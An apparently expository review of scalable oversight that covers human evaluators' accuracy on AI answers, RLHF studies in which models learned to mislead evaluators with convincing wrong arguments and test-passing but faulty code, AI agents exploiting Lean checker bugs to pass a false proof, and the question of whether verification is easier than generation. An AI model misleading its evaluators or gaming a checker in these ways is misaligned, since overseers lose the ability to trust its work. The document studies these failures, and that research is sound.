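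Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the model's own 75%, so they would have done better on average by always copying its direct answer. Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which that answer was wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had argued for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had drawn out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from separate questions, or both. By this count, probing the model overturned about one in five of its wrong answers.

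Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options, a simpler procedure similar to debate. This did not raise their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no measurable difference. The 71% is consistent with a review of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, in which people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. This typically happened when the AI system was the more accurate of the two.

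Participants in the first experiment spent a median of about seven minutes per question, which may be too short, and could not look anything up. The second experiment gave participants more time and let them search online. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK worked through 48 questions each and were paid at least $840. For each question, they recorded how likely they thought each option was, read an answer written by GPT-4, and recorded their view again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final verdict. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

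The list did not improve final accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts judged only about 40% of its suggestions likely to be productive. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer and also averaged 73%. This group was small and its scores ranged from 50% to 90%, but its top two scorers outscored all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

Online research also made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The effect remained when the researchers offered the last 39 of them $15 for each correct verdict. Recchia and colleagues think that people may have become surer of the conclusion each time they confirmed any claim in the argument for it. For example, one question asks for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differ in a single word. GPT-4's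 answer begins by explaining the opening words, which are the same in both. A reader who confirms that GPT-4 translated those words correctly may well trust the answer more, even though this doesn't help them tell which option is right.

Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. Some questions could mislead any non-expert who searches for the answer, and the ten people who never saw an AI answer were wrong about as often as everybody else. A cleaner test would use the same questions, show one group a wrong answer and another group a right one, and compare what they believe after equal research. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, adds that the failure to find a benefit applies only to the simple procedures tested and is weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

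The experiment suggests that evaluators need more than extra time. These evaluators had twenty minutes with a search engine, far longer than most feedback allows. They were still no more accurate than the model they were checking, and the time spent searching made them more confident in some of its mistakes.

### Training that exploits the evaluator

In all these experiments, the model stayed the same while people judged it. Wen and colleagues were the first to test systematically how training a model on a reward based on human judgement affects evaluators' accuracy.

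For reading questions, the researchers used a version of Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is small by the standards of commercial models. The model received a question about a story and two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers trained it in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about such stories. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask questions and compare two models' answers. To write the programs, the researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder, a model of similar size, on the two-test reward described earlier.

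The researchers then took 250 questions from each task and had people judge the models' answers from before and after this training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each one. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

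| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The false acceptance rate rose by about 24 percentage points on reading and 18 on programs. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two options, which is worse than chance.

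The evaluators were no less careful after the model was trained. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors when judging the trained model, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

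Evaluators' comments help explain what training changed. Before training, the reading model often undermined itself, for example by starting with an argument for option A and finishing with one for option B, and the evidence it invented was sometimes nonsensical. After training, it argued consistently and invented better evidence. In one answer about academic publishing, it supported the wrong option with passages full of economic statistics, and the evaluator accepted the answer because of them. Wrong programs written before training typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those written after it could pass all of the three to five tests that evaluators tried. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading the code and relied on their tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the evaluator accepted only the one from the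 trained model, although it passed 27% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier one passed 58%.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors fooled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

None of this establishes that the model represented its answers as false. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It recognised bad code almost perfectly when the code came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the models in their own study. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* interprets this as the detector failing to carry over to a new task, which leaves open whether the model has some internal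 sign of its errors.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of task and evaluators of one skill level, who worked under short time limits and gave simple right-or-wrong verdicts. They also had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they used the two tests instead.

### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the study's code cut off each story after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), so the reading model received only about a tenth of the average story during training. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the short and full versions, it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but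 none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded. In their reruns of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

They then repeated the training that used the general reward model, with three changes. The model and its judge both saw the full story, a newer Llama model replaced the old one, and the model reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. This suggests that a model will learn to answer correctly when it has the information to do so and its judge has the information to tell whether it did.

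In their rerun, Chandna and colleagues also tried shortening the stories again while keeping the other changes. The model then learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Because the text was still missing, this is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original result. More importantly, they did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They looked for falling accuracy, but a model whose accuracy stays near chance while its reward rises may still be learning to sound convincing. Even in the corrected run, 28% of the answers were wrong, and nobody measured how many of those a person would have accepted.

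Both effects could happen at once. Suppose the corrected training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and also raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept from 47% to 70%, as in the original study. If evaluators accept 90% of right answers, the share of approved answers that are right would still rise from 65% to 77%, because there would be far fewer wrong answers, though each would be harder to catch.

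The programming result also has faults, though milder ones. The experiment's code cut off the task description in roughly a third of cases and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming models with these faults fixed, so it is unknown how much of the 18-point rise would remain.

The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that the missing information was a deliberate part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check a long source. Chandna and colleagues replied that the paper never mentions this. The defence has some merit for the hardest questions, where neither the model nor its judge can work out the answer. Under those conditions, the study found that real people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary training on questions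 the model could answer correctly, where the size of the effect is unknown. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial products that learned from user feedback.

### Whether AI errors are harder to catch than human ones

Human experts also make mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this problem to be worse when AI agents do the research. They argue for these reasons but don't measure them, and they acknowledge that many current AI errors are relatively easy to catch.

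Optimisation pressure is the best-supported reason. If training rewards work that reviewers approve, the remaining errors will tend to be ones they miss. Wen's programs fit this pattern, because the trained model made fewer of the slips that programmers look for first. Human researchers also learn what pleases reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the pressure on an AI model is stronger. In the corrected reading experiment, however, much of the pressure improved accuracy when being right was feasible and the judge could see the source, so this argument applies mainly to tasks where sounding right is easier than being right.

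Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make alien mistakes, which a person would be unlikely to make and a reviewer therefore wouldn't look for. In their example, an agent tests whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals and saves the test in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test can see from the name that it is being tested. The experiments give little support to alien mistakes as a reason evaluators accept wrong answers, because strange mistakes were often the easiest to notice. Evaluators caught Wen's untrained model when it switched sides in the middle of an argument, and Recchia's participants caught GPT-3.5 when it contradicted itself. An alien mistake is dangerous if it also leaves no visible trace, as with the file name, and training on approval would probably remove the visible ones first.

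More capable models may make arguments that humans cannot understand, for instance because the arguments rely on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns learned from vast amounts of data. The closest thing to a test of this prediction is Wen's study, in which evaluators often approved tangled code that they could not follow. Reviewers could instead refuse to accept any argument they can't follow. This would keep them from accepting wrong arguments of this kind, but they would also reject some good work. The deference in Recchia's experiments suggests that many reviewers would not keep to this rule with a model that is usually right.

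The volume of AI research is another concern, since reviewers may have to hurry. A reviewer with 40 hours can spend 20 hours on each paper if there are two, but only two hours on each if there are twenty. The timed reading task supports this concern by showing that people judge badly when they can't read the material. But more time did not help the freelancers who spent 20 minutes on each question, so slowing down would help only reviewers who know enough to use the extra time. Volume is the easiest of the five concerns to control, because an organisation can decline to rely on work that nobody has had time to read.

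The remaining reason is that copies of one model share mistakes. This has more to do with how people combine results than with whether they can spot an error in any single result.

A direct test would give the same reviewers work by people and by AI agents, with known errors in both, and compare the share of errors they miss in each. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team tries to find them with AI help. This would show which deliberate errors escape review, but the results may not apply to the unintentional errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues, since the detector in Wen's study worked on deliberate sabotage but failed on errors that nobody had planned.

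## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Most remedies for weak human judgement assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it, although Recchia's freelancers struggled to catch a model's mistakes. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls this assumption a common theme of scalable oversight methods. If it is right, someone who could never write a certain kind of proof or program could still train a model to write good ones.

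The argument has three premises:

1. Checking an answer takes less skill or time than finding it.
2. What the judge can check is all that makes the answer good.
3. Both of these stay true when training has optimised the answer to pass the check.

If all three hold, a weaker judge can supervise a stronger producer.

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* uses sudoku as an example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to produce. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates, while checking a completed grid is trivial. A grid that passes the check is correct, no matter how clever the solver is. The essay also points out that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but people can quickly tell whether the site works. This example is weaker because a visitor who sees the photos loading can't tell whether the site also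 leaks private messages.

### Leike's case

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, planned to have AI systems do most of the research on making AI safe, while people concentrated on evaluating that research. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* defends the plan partly on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation", which Leike thinks holds in many domains. Football spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play well. Shoppers can compare two phones without being able to build one. Companies assess employees' work in far less time than it took to do, and if they couldn't, they would promote and fire people more or less at random.

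Leike's evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about twelve hours to review, yet reviewing committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Leike also limits his conclusion to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, which is a different task from writing one that advances knowledge.

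He adds that if safety research were no easier to evaluate than to do, human researchers would be in trouble too, because anyone who found a solution couldn't convince others that it worked. This argument is a reason to hope the principle holds, but it isn't evidence for the principle. A research community can also take years to be convinced, and training a model requires verdicts much sooner.

Leike himself lists exceptions to the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure what is in the bottle without expensive laboratory equipment, so low-quality products often flood the market. His main caveat is that answers designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used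 in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible won't look for it.

In the recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike again grants the exceptions but maintains that checking is easier than producing for academic research, including safety research. His 2026 report of little progress on hard fuzzy tasks doesn't refute this, but those are the tasks where his plan most needed checking to be easier.

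### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that checking an answer is not, in general, easier than producing it. His counterexample was the question of whether a computer program halts, meaning that it eventually stops. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it halts.

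Readers objected that the comparison was lopsided, because the producer needs only one simple program while the checker has to deal with every program anyone might write. A sensible judge, they argued, would reject any program that doesn't obviously halt and ask for a simpler one. Wentworth answered that a producer trying to get past the judge would look for programs that seem to obviously halt but don't. The argument had then moved from halting to whether checking stays reliable when the producer is optimising to pass.

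Wentworth restated his view in 2024, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, using the things in his house as examples. He expects that researching almost any of them in depth would reveal avoidable flaws he hadn't noticed. For instance, a desk and screen may hold the user's neck at an awkward angle, causing pain much later, when its source is no longer obvious. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that don't affect what people buy. He concludes that a single property can block delegation if it is both essential and hard to check, even if the others are easy to check.

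Several readers replied that he had changed the claim, since checking an answer can be easier than producing one without being easy. A buyer who overlooks a fault in a refrigerator would still find it harder to build a better refrigerator than to inspect this one.

A buyer needs to know whether checking a product is easier than building it. Training a model is more demanding, because the judge must be accurate and fast enough to produce thousands of verdicts. Suppose a research result takes 1,000 hours to produce and 100 to check thoroughly. Checking takes a tenth of the time, but 10,000 thorough verdicts would still take a million hours. Developers would have to use quicker checks, and the model would learn to pass those.

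### What NP does and does not show

Both sides refer to complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check that quickly. Formally, there must be a fast checking program $V$ and a polynomial $p$ such that

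$$\text{the answer for } x \text{ is yes} \iff \text{some } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ satisfies } V(x,w)=1.$$

For example, $x$ might be a list of students and their exams, and the question might be whether the exams fit into ten time slots without a clash. The certificate $w$ is a timetable that does this. Finding one may take a very long search, but checking one only requires looking at each student's exams.

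Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have answers that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. Leike counts this in favour of his principle that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Wentworth points out that NP includes only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. The conjecture therefore implies that some easily checked problems are harder to solve than to check, but it doesn't show how many of the questions people care about are easy to check.

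The definition is also one-sided. A timetable proves that ten slots are enough, but there may be no comparably short proof that they are not enough. Similarly, one bad input proves that a program has a fault, but there may be no such short proof that it has none.

Many tasks fall outside this theory. Wentworth says that choosing the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values is not in NP. One reader corrected him, noting that the choice isn't a mathematical problem until someone can write down the condition that the best refrigerator must meet. Neither faster computers nor a proof that P and NP differ would help anyone write down that condition.

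### Factoring, prose, rare faults and absence

Factoring is a clear case where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Multiplying the pair also fully determines whether the answer is right, so no amount of training can make a wrong pair pass the check.

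Checking an answer can be harder than producing it. Suppose the task is to supply a number that is the product of exactly two primes. The producer can multiply two primes and submit the result, but a judge who sees only that number would in general have to factor it. If the judge also requires the two primes, the check becomes easy. How hard an answer is to check therefore depends partly on what the producer must submit with it.

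A proof written in prose is meant to be that sort of supporting evidence, but it leaves steps for the reader to fill in. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the flawed one, and checking cutting-edge work may not be substantially easier than producing it. He would prefer ten papers a year with computer-checked proofs, provided he could read the formal statements.

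In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), Hiroki Fukui, a psychiatrist who works on mathematics with AI, describes how a gap in a proof can go unnoticed in prose. He had tried to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers, and his sixty-page argument relied on certain polynomials not being squares. But a polynomial that isn't a square can still take square values. For example, $t^2+1$ is not the square of any polynomial, yet at $t=0$ it equals 1. A reader who accepts the true statement about polynomials can easily miss that the proof needed a stronger one about numbers. Fukui saw the gap only when he tried to write the step in a formal language and had to state the missing claim separately.

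Random tests usually catch a program's common faults but miss rare ones. If a program fails on one input in ten, twenty random tests will catch the fault 88% of the time. If it fails on one in a million, a thousand random tests will miss the fault 99.9% of the time. Training on test results therefore removes common faults and leaves rare ones, such as the error in the leap-year program. A malicious author can also make the program misbehave only when it receives a particular password. Reading the code might reveal this, unless the author has disguised it. Leike concedes that when a judge can't safely run a suspicious program, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. The idea behind using critics is that the judge's task is much easier once someone names the bad input.

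Claims that something is absent are hard to check in the same way. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 5% chance of having no cases. A two-year trial of any size will miss a harm that takes twenty years to appear.

Some absence claims are nevertheless easy to check. A prime number has no smaller divisor except 1, and nobody can try every possible divisor of a 1,000-digit number. But in a standard randomised test, a number that isn't prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing twenty independent rounds is less than one in a trillion. The test works because mathematicians have proved that a fault, if there is one, will probably show up in any given round. Tests of drugs and ordinary programs come with no such guarantee.

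Judges can sometimes make an answer easier to check by restricting what the producer may submit. For example, a programmer might claim that a function has no side effects, meaning that it returns a value and changes nothing else. In an ordinary programming language, a reviewer may have to trace every call to confirm this, but some languages make hidden changes impossible to express. Many websites similarly let users format comments with a few simple marks instead of arbitrary web code. Where no restriction or explanation is available, Leike would discard the answer even if the model "knows" it is right.

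### What a proof checker verifies

The argument is strongest in mathematics, because a computer can do the checking. About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) says he knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article in this strict form.

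Lean makes strict proofs practical. A person or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, using definitions and earlier results from a shared library called Mathlib. Automated procedures fill in many routine steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The judge doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof or the software that helped, because the kernel will reject a bad step.

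Compiling a Lean file doesn't by itself show that the theorem has been proved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also tells readers to confirm that Lean checked the file with the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Without the axiom check, an author could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is an extreme example of this. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says where the zeta function equals zero, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. In the accompanying four-page note, Fukui reports, Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

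A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann Hypothesis as Mathlib states it, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one of these checkers checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

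Thus people who could not have found the proof, and had not understood it, established that it was correct. Checking the proof took far less work than finding it, the check covered every step, and persuasive writing could not influence the result. This is the clearest example so far of a weaker judge verifying a stronger producer's work.

### From the intended question to the formal one

Somebody still has to decide whether the formal statement means what people intended to ask.

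The zeta function has no value at the point 1, but functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so Lean assigned it one that nobody had deliberately chosen. Fukui recounts that an early formal version of the Riemann Hypothesis depended on this value. If it had been zero, the point 1 would have counted as a counterexample, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Mathematicians showed that the value was about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point 1.

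*ProofVMM* (2026), a study of how to audit Lean proofs, found that such default values were a recurring source of error. For example, Lean sets the greatest lower bound of an empty set of numbers to 0, so the theorem "the greatest lower bound of these distances is 0" could be true merely because there are no distances.

Even careful people often make translation mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then audited them and found mistakes in 11. The audit also found that the published theorem in another seven papers was false as stated because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. The paper also reports that Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of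 this kind by October 2026.

Could a computer check the translation too? Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that it can't, even in principle:

1. To prove mechanically that a formal statement $S$ expresses an informal question $Q$, a program needs a formal version of $Q$, say $S'$.
2. Whether $S'$ expresses $Q$ is the same kind of question again.
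3. The process can end only when a person judges that some formal statement has the intended meaning.

The reasoning is sound for proof, but people don't have to find the mistakes unaided. AI audits caught errors in the *Annals* translations that human reviewers had missed, and the researchers then only had to confirm them. A second formal version can also help, because if two people state a problem differently and Lean proves the versions equivalent, a misunderstanding would have to affect both. According to Fukui, Sutherland did something like this for the Riemann Hypothesis by linking it to inequalities about whole numbers.

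Optimisation adds a further risk when the producer also writes the formal statement, because answering an easier or trivial version of the question may be the quickest way to pass the check. The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was safe from this because experts had written and examined it before the proof existed. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for ordinary research. The author first writes down the exact claim in their own words, and the AI system may not change it without permission. The paper ranks a changed statement as the worst kind of failure, because readers would take the result as an answer to the original question.

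### Ten results and 218 definitions

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much people still have to check after the kernel has checked a proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a complete Lean proof. The proofs came to 20.6 MB. The files containing only the formal statements came to 55.6 KB, about 0.26% of the total, so a person who trusted the kernel could skip nearly all of the material.

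The statements were short but difficult to read because they introduced 218 new definitions, many for concepts that mathematicians had already named. For instance, a statement about the difficulty of a problem used in cryptography came with its own definitions of a Turing machine and of NP. A reader had to compare each such definition with the usual meaning. OpenAI's records listed the development as "agent-reviewed", which Kallel and El Louadi take to mean that no human specialist had checked whether the statements were faithful.

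They argue that mechanical checking also removes a benefit of ordinary reading. Someone who works through a proof line by line learns what its terms mean and may notice anything odd in the theorem. When a program checks the lines, someone has to examine the meaning separately. OpenAI reported computing costs of under $2,000 per problem, so the number of proofs can grow much faster than the number of specialists who can examine what they mean.

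One of the ten results led to a public dispute. It was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says roughly that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra built out of them. Within a day, a critic objected that OpenAI's groups lacked a property that the conjecture requires. Others found an apparent mistake in the criticism and questioned where it came from, and some people asked language models who was right. The argument was still unresolved when Kallel and El Louadi wrote four weeks later.

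They conclude from this case that an auditor can't always settle a dispute by reading the formal statement, but their own description suggests that reading it could have settled this one. The formal theorem includes the disputed property, defined in the standard way, and the kernel accepted the proof, so the groups have the property. Only the other definitions could still differ from what Connes meant, and a specialist who knows Lean could check them in the statement's 223 lines. The argument went on because nobody qualified had publicly done so.

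Later work made the dispute less important. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, report that another mathematician, working independently of OpenAI with AI help, found a different pair of groups that refutes the conjecture. They also examined 18 assessments of the ten results, and no confirmed mathematical error in a main result had survived. In one case, a reviewer had correctly found a fault in a formula, but OpenAI had not written that formula. Software had lost a bar above a symbol when extracting text from a PDF, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success.

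### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton reject the idea that a machine check can make something a proof. With Alan Perlis, they argued in 1979 that people come to believe theorems through a social process of reading, criticising, simplifying and reusing them. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies this argument to OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026, of which Lean had verified 162. Its three objections concern definitions, trust in the software, and usefulness.

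On definitions, DeMillo and Lipton recall Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, $V-E+F=2$, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. Euler assumed that a solid has no holes. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0 instead, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples to work out which solids the theorem should cover. DeMillo and Lipton expect the same trouble with formal definitions, and the mistakes in the *Annals* translations support them. But they also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, which the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis refutes.

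They also ask who checks the checker. In 2026, AI agents found ways to exploit bugs in Lean, and a false "disproof" of a famous problem, the Collatz conjecture, passed both the kernel and an independent checker that had the same weakness. This is optimisation pressure on the checker itself. More independent checkers reduce the risk if their faults differ, and Fukui notes that two of those used on the Riemann Hypothesis have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. DeMillo and Lipton overstate the problem when they say that mathematicians must also trust the reasoning of the AI model that wrote the proof, because the kernel exists to make that trust unnecessary. OpenAI's withdrawal of several manuscripts also doesn't count against Lean unless some of them were among the 162, which DeMillo and Lipton do not claim.

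Their strongest objection is about usefulness. They say that a verified proof nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, verified or not, and teaches mathematicians nothing they could use on another problem. They challenge AI developers to present one result at a conference and answer questions from the audience. Alpöge might have struggled with such an audience on the day he released his proof, but the check had already shown that the theorem was true. One reliable bit is also enough to serve as the reward when training a model to prove a given statement.

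Fukui replies that the social process now happens before and after the proof is checked. People used to establish correctness by reading the proof. With a proof checker, they first decide what the formal statement should say, and afterwards they try to understand why it is true. The effort to understand had already begun for the Riemann Hypothesis. Within five days, a rewrite had cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 113,000, and mathematicians had proposed a joint project to produce a proof that people can read.

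He separates five things that journals ask referees to judge: whether the argument is correct, whether it proves what it claims to, whether the result matters, whether others can understand it, and who deserves credit. Lean settles the first and helps with the second. Unless the problem is already famous, someone usually still has to judge whether the result matters. Experiments and proposals also usually lack a formal statement that a program like Lean could check.

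## Expert review

Developers can ask a subject expert to check an answer when no program can. In Bowman's sandwiching experiment, experts' estimated score on the exam questions was far above that of people without specialist training. Experts also supply most gold labels, so their mistakes distort the measured accuracy of every other evaluator.

### What an expert adds

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical study of whom laypeople should trust, defines an expert on a subject as someone who holds more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than most people do. An expert must also know a substantial amount about the subject, because being slightly less wrong than a badly misinformed public is not enough, and must be able to use this knowledge to answer new questions. A person can have a reputation for expertise without meeting these conditions.

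Goldman also distinguishes a field's main questions from questions about the state of the evidence and what leading researchers think of it. A person can know the literature thoroughly and still be largely wrong about the main questions. Knowing the literature is still useful to a reviewer, for example when reviewing AI-written proofs.

For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 mathematicians to referee AI systems' solutions to ten research problems with unpublished answers. One solution was a supposedly complete proof that a random process has at most one stable long-run distribution. Its key step relied on a known result holding everywhere, but that result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that exceptions are possible. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error, but all three referees recommended rejection. Another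 solution relied on a theorem attributed to an earlier paper by the person who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. A reader who didn't know the paper would have seen a short, valid deduction with a precise reference.

Experts may be unreliable too. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', or even than chance, and that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases. This can't apply to the referees who spotted the invented theorem, because they recognised something they knew. It is more worrying for research proposals, where even a specialist has to guess how the work will turn out.

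### Choosing between rival experts

An evaluator who reads conflicting answers from two models is in the same position as a novice who has to decide whom to believe when two apparent experts contradict each other. Another specialist could compare the experts' claims with what she already knows, but the novice has no opinions on the subject that he trusts and no time to become an expert.

Goldman argues, against some philosophers, that a novice's trust in an expert need not be blind. A novice who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that those reasons are better than a rival expert's. He lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, assessments by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. He was writing about people, and some of these sources apply better than others when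 the expert is a model.

A novice can't judge most of the claims in a technical argument, but he can watch how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quickness and polish, because a well-coached witness has them too. This kind of evidence is suspect when it comes from a model trained on approval, since Wen's models learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The mathematicians in First Proof found that AI solutions tended to work through routine steps meticulously and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes with a remark that the key claim followed from "standard arguments". A novice who took thoroughness as a sign of quality would have been reassured by the detail in the routine steps.

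Agreement from other experts helps only if they would have noticed a mistake. Let $H$ be the disputed claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the events that two experts believe it. Learning that both believe $H$ multiplies the odds in its favour by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

Suppose each expert would believe $H$ 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A novice who starts at even odds should be 80% sure of $H$ after hearing that one expert believes it, and 94% sure after hearing that a second expert independently reached the same view. If the second expert simply repeats the first, the second is certain to agree whether or not $H$ is true, so the novice should stay at 80%. The same is true if the second expert adopts the first's view 80% of the time, whether or not it is right.

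A second answer from the same model is close to a repetition of the first. Goldman argues that a second opinion can add something if its holder has separate evidence or has critically examined the first expert's reasons. By that standard, a model that reruns an experiment adds more than one that reads the first model's report and agrees.

A degree or licence is an assessment by people who already know the field. A model's nearest equivalent is a benchmark score, which can be a poor guide to other work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on an index of benchmark results kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch graded the two models' work by hand, Fable 5.2 finished 17 percentage points ahead.

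To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a review of published studies of new cancer drugs. The review found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A model isn't paid, but training it on people's approval similarly biases it towards answers they will accept, and its developer profits when they accept them. This is a reason for caution about such models in general, but it seldom helps in choosing between two of them.

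The people who test models can also have conflicts of interest. First Proof accepted donations from Anthropic and from OpenAI, whose ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was one of the systems tested. The organisers didn't use these donations to pay the editors. They required the mathematicians who set the problems not to be employed by AI companies from March to September 2026, and they gave the referees solutions labelled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger.

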